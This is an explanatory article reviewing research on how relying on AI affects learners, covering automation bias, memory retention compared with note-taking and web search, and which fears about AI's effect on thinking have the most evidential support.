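As AI makes fewer mistakes, people may become less likely to catch the ones that remain. Suppose a student checks ten answers from a chatbot. If one answer in three is wrong, the student has a 98% chance of finding at least one mistake and will learn to be careful. If one in a hundred is wrong, the chance falls to about 10%, and most students who check will decide that checking is a waste of time. Psychologists call the result automation bias, the tendency to accept what a system produces because it seems competent, even when it conflicts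 with one's own knowledge.

Checking AI's answers also takes knowledge. Zana Buçinca, who studies how people work with AI, told TIME (2026) that plans for humans to supervise AI assume people can tell whether it is right or wrong. Students who have skipped the practice may not be able to tell.

AI can also make people less willing to admit that they don't know something. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this effect even when the advice was wrong and people had an incentive to be accurate. But the researchers chose questions that the AI would almost always get wrong. They acknowledge that the effect may differ when AI is usually right, and in that case it may be sensible to give its answer instead of saying "I don't know".

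### How much do people remember?

Most studies of memory suggest that people retain less when AI prepares the material for them. Choudhuri and colleagues summarise two of these studies. Kreijkes and colleagues reported that secondary school students who relied on AI-written notes found the reading task easier and put in less effort, but remembered less than students who made their own notes. Barcaui found that undergraduates who had unrestricted access to ChatGPT while learning did substantially worse on tests several weeks later.

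There are exceptions, such as the Middlebury students, who were still ahead a week after studying with ChatGPT. The difference may come from what AI replaced. Students who make their own notes have to decide what matters and put it into words. Ready-made notes remove that step, but a student who asks a chatbot to explain a difficult paragraph may still do it.

*PAUSE* also describes a study of 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program over ten years. After the release of ChatGPT, students spent much less time on problems that AI could easily solve, and they later did worse on supervised questions that tested what they had retained. Nobody assigned these students to use AI, so other changes could have contributed. But if students reduced their time mainly on the problems that AI could solve, a general loss of interest in school is less likely to explain the change.

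The most useful comparison for Gallup's question is between AI and web search, since most people would otherwise search the web to look something up. The MIT essay study made this comparison on a small scale. People who had used a search engine could quote from their essays about as well as people who had used no tools, while the ChatGPT group did significantly worse. This counts against the idea that every outside aid weakens memory. But the ChatGPT group may have done worse only because people remember sentences they wrote better than sentences a chatbot wrote.

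Web search can create false confidence too. Zhang cites a 2021 study in which people who had used Google mistook what they found for their own knowledge and overestimated how well they could answer questions without the internet. In a 2023 study, people who searched for explanations online became more confident in their own ability to explain. Search engine users still have to choose and compare pages. A chatbot does this for them, so the false confidence could be stronger with AI, but neither study tested this.

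### Which fear has the most support?

Many researchers think it is too early to answer the broader question. According to Zhang, *Nature*'s feature found no settled answer on whether AI weakens critical thinking, because the tools are new and varied, the results conflict and few rigorous long-term studies exist. Illingworth and Austin (2026) disagree about what some of the evidence proves, but they write in *AI Changes the Learner. But Do We Know How?* that no study has yet shown that AI lastingly changes a learner's judgement. The long study of Chinese schools doesn't contradict this, because its exam scores measured knowledge of school subjects, not judgement in general.

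Of the fears about facts, new ideas and careful thinking, the evidence so far best supports the fear that people who use AI will remember fewer facts. Researchers have tested students' memory directly, in some cases weeks later, and most of the results are consistent with it. The fear that people will end up with less accurate information has much weaker support. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people got more answers right with an AI that was wrong about half the time than with no AI.

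The worry about careful thinking comes second. Randomised experiments show that people accept mistakes from AI that they would otherwise have avoided. But the same people check more when they have a reason to, which suggests that they still have the ability to think carefully and often don't use it. The evidence that this ability declines comes mainly from self-reports and the final session of one small study.

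The fear that AI weakens people's ability to come up with new ideas has the least support. AI probably makes a group's ideas more alike, which harms a class or a company, but Gallup asked about a different harm. A student whose idea resembles everyone else's may still be able to think of another one on their own.
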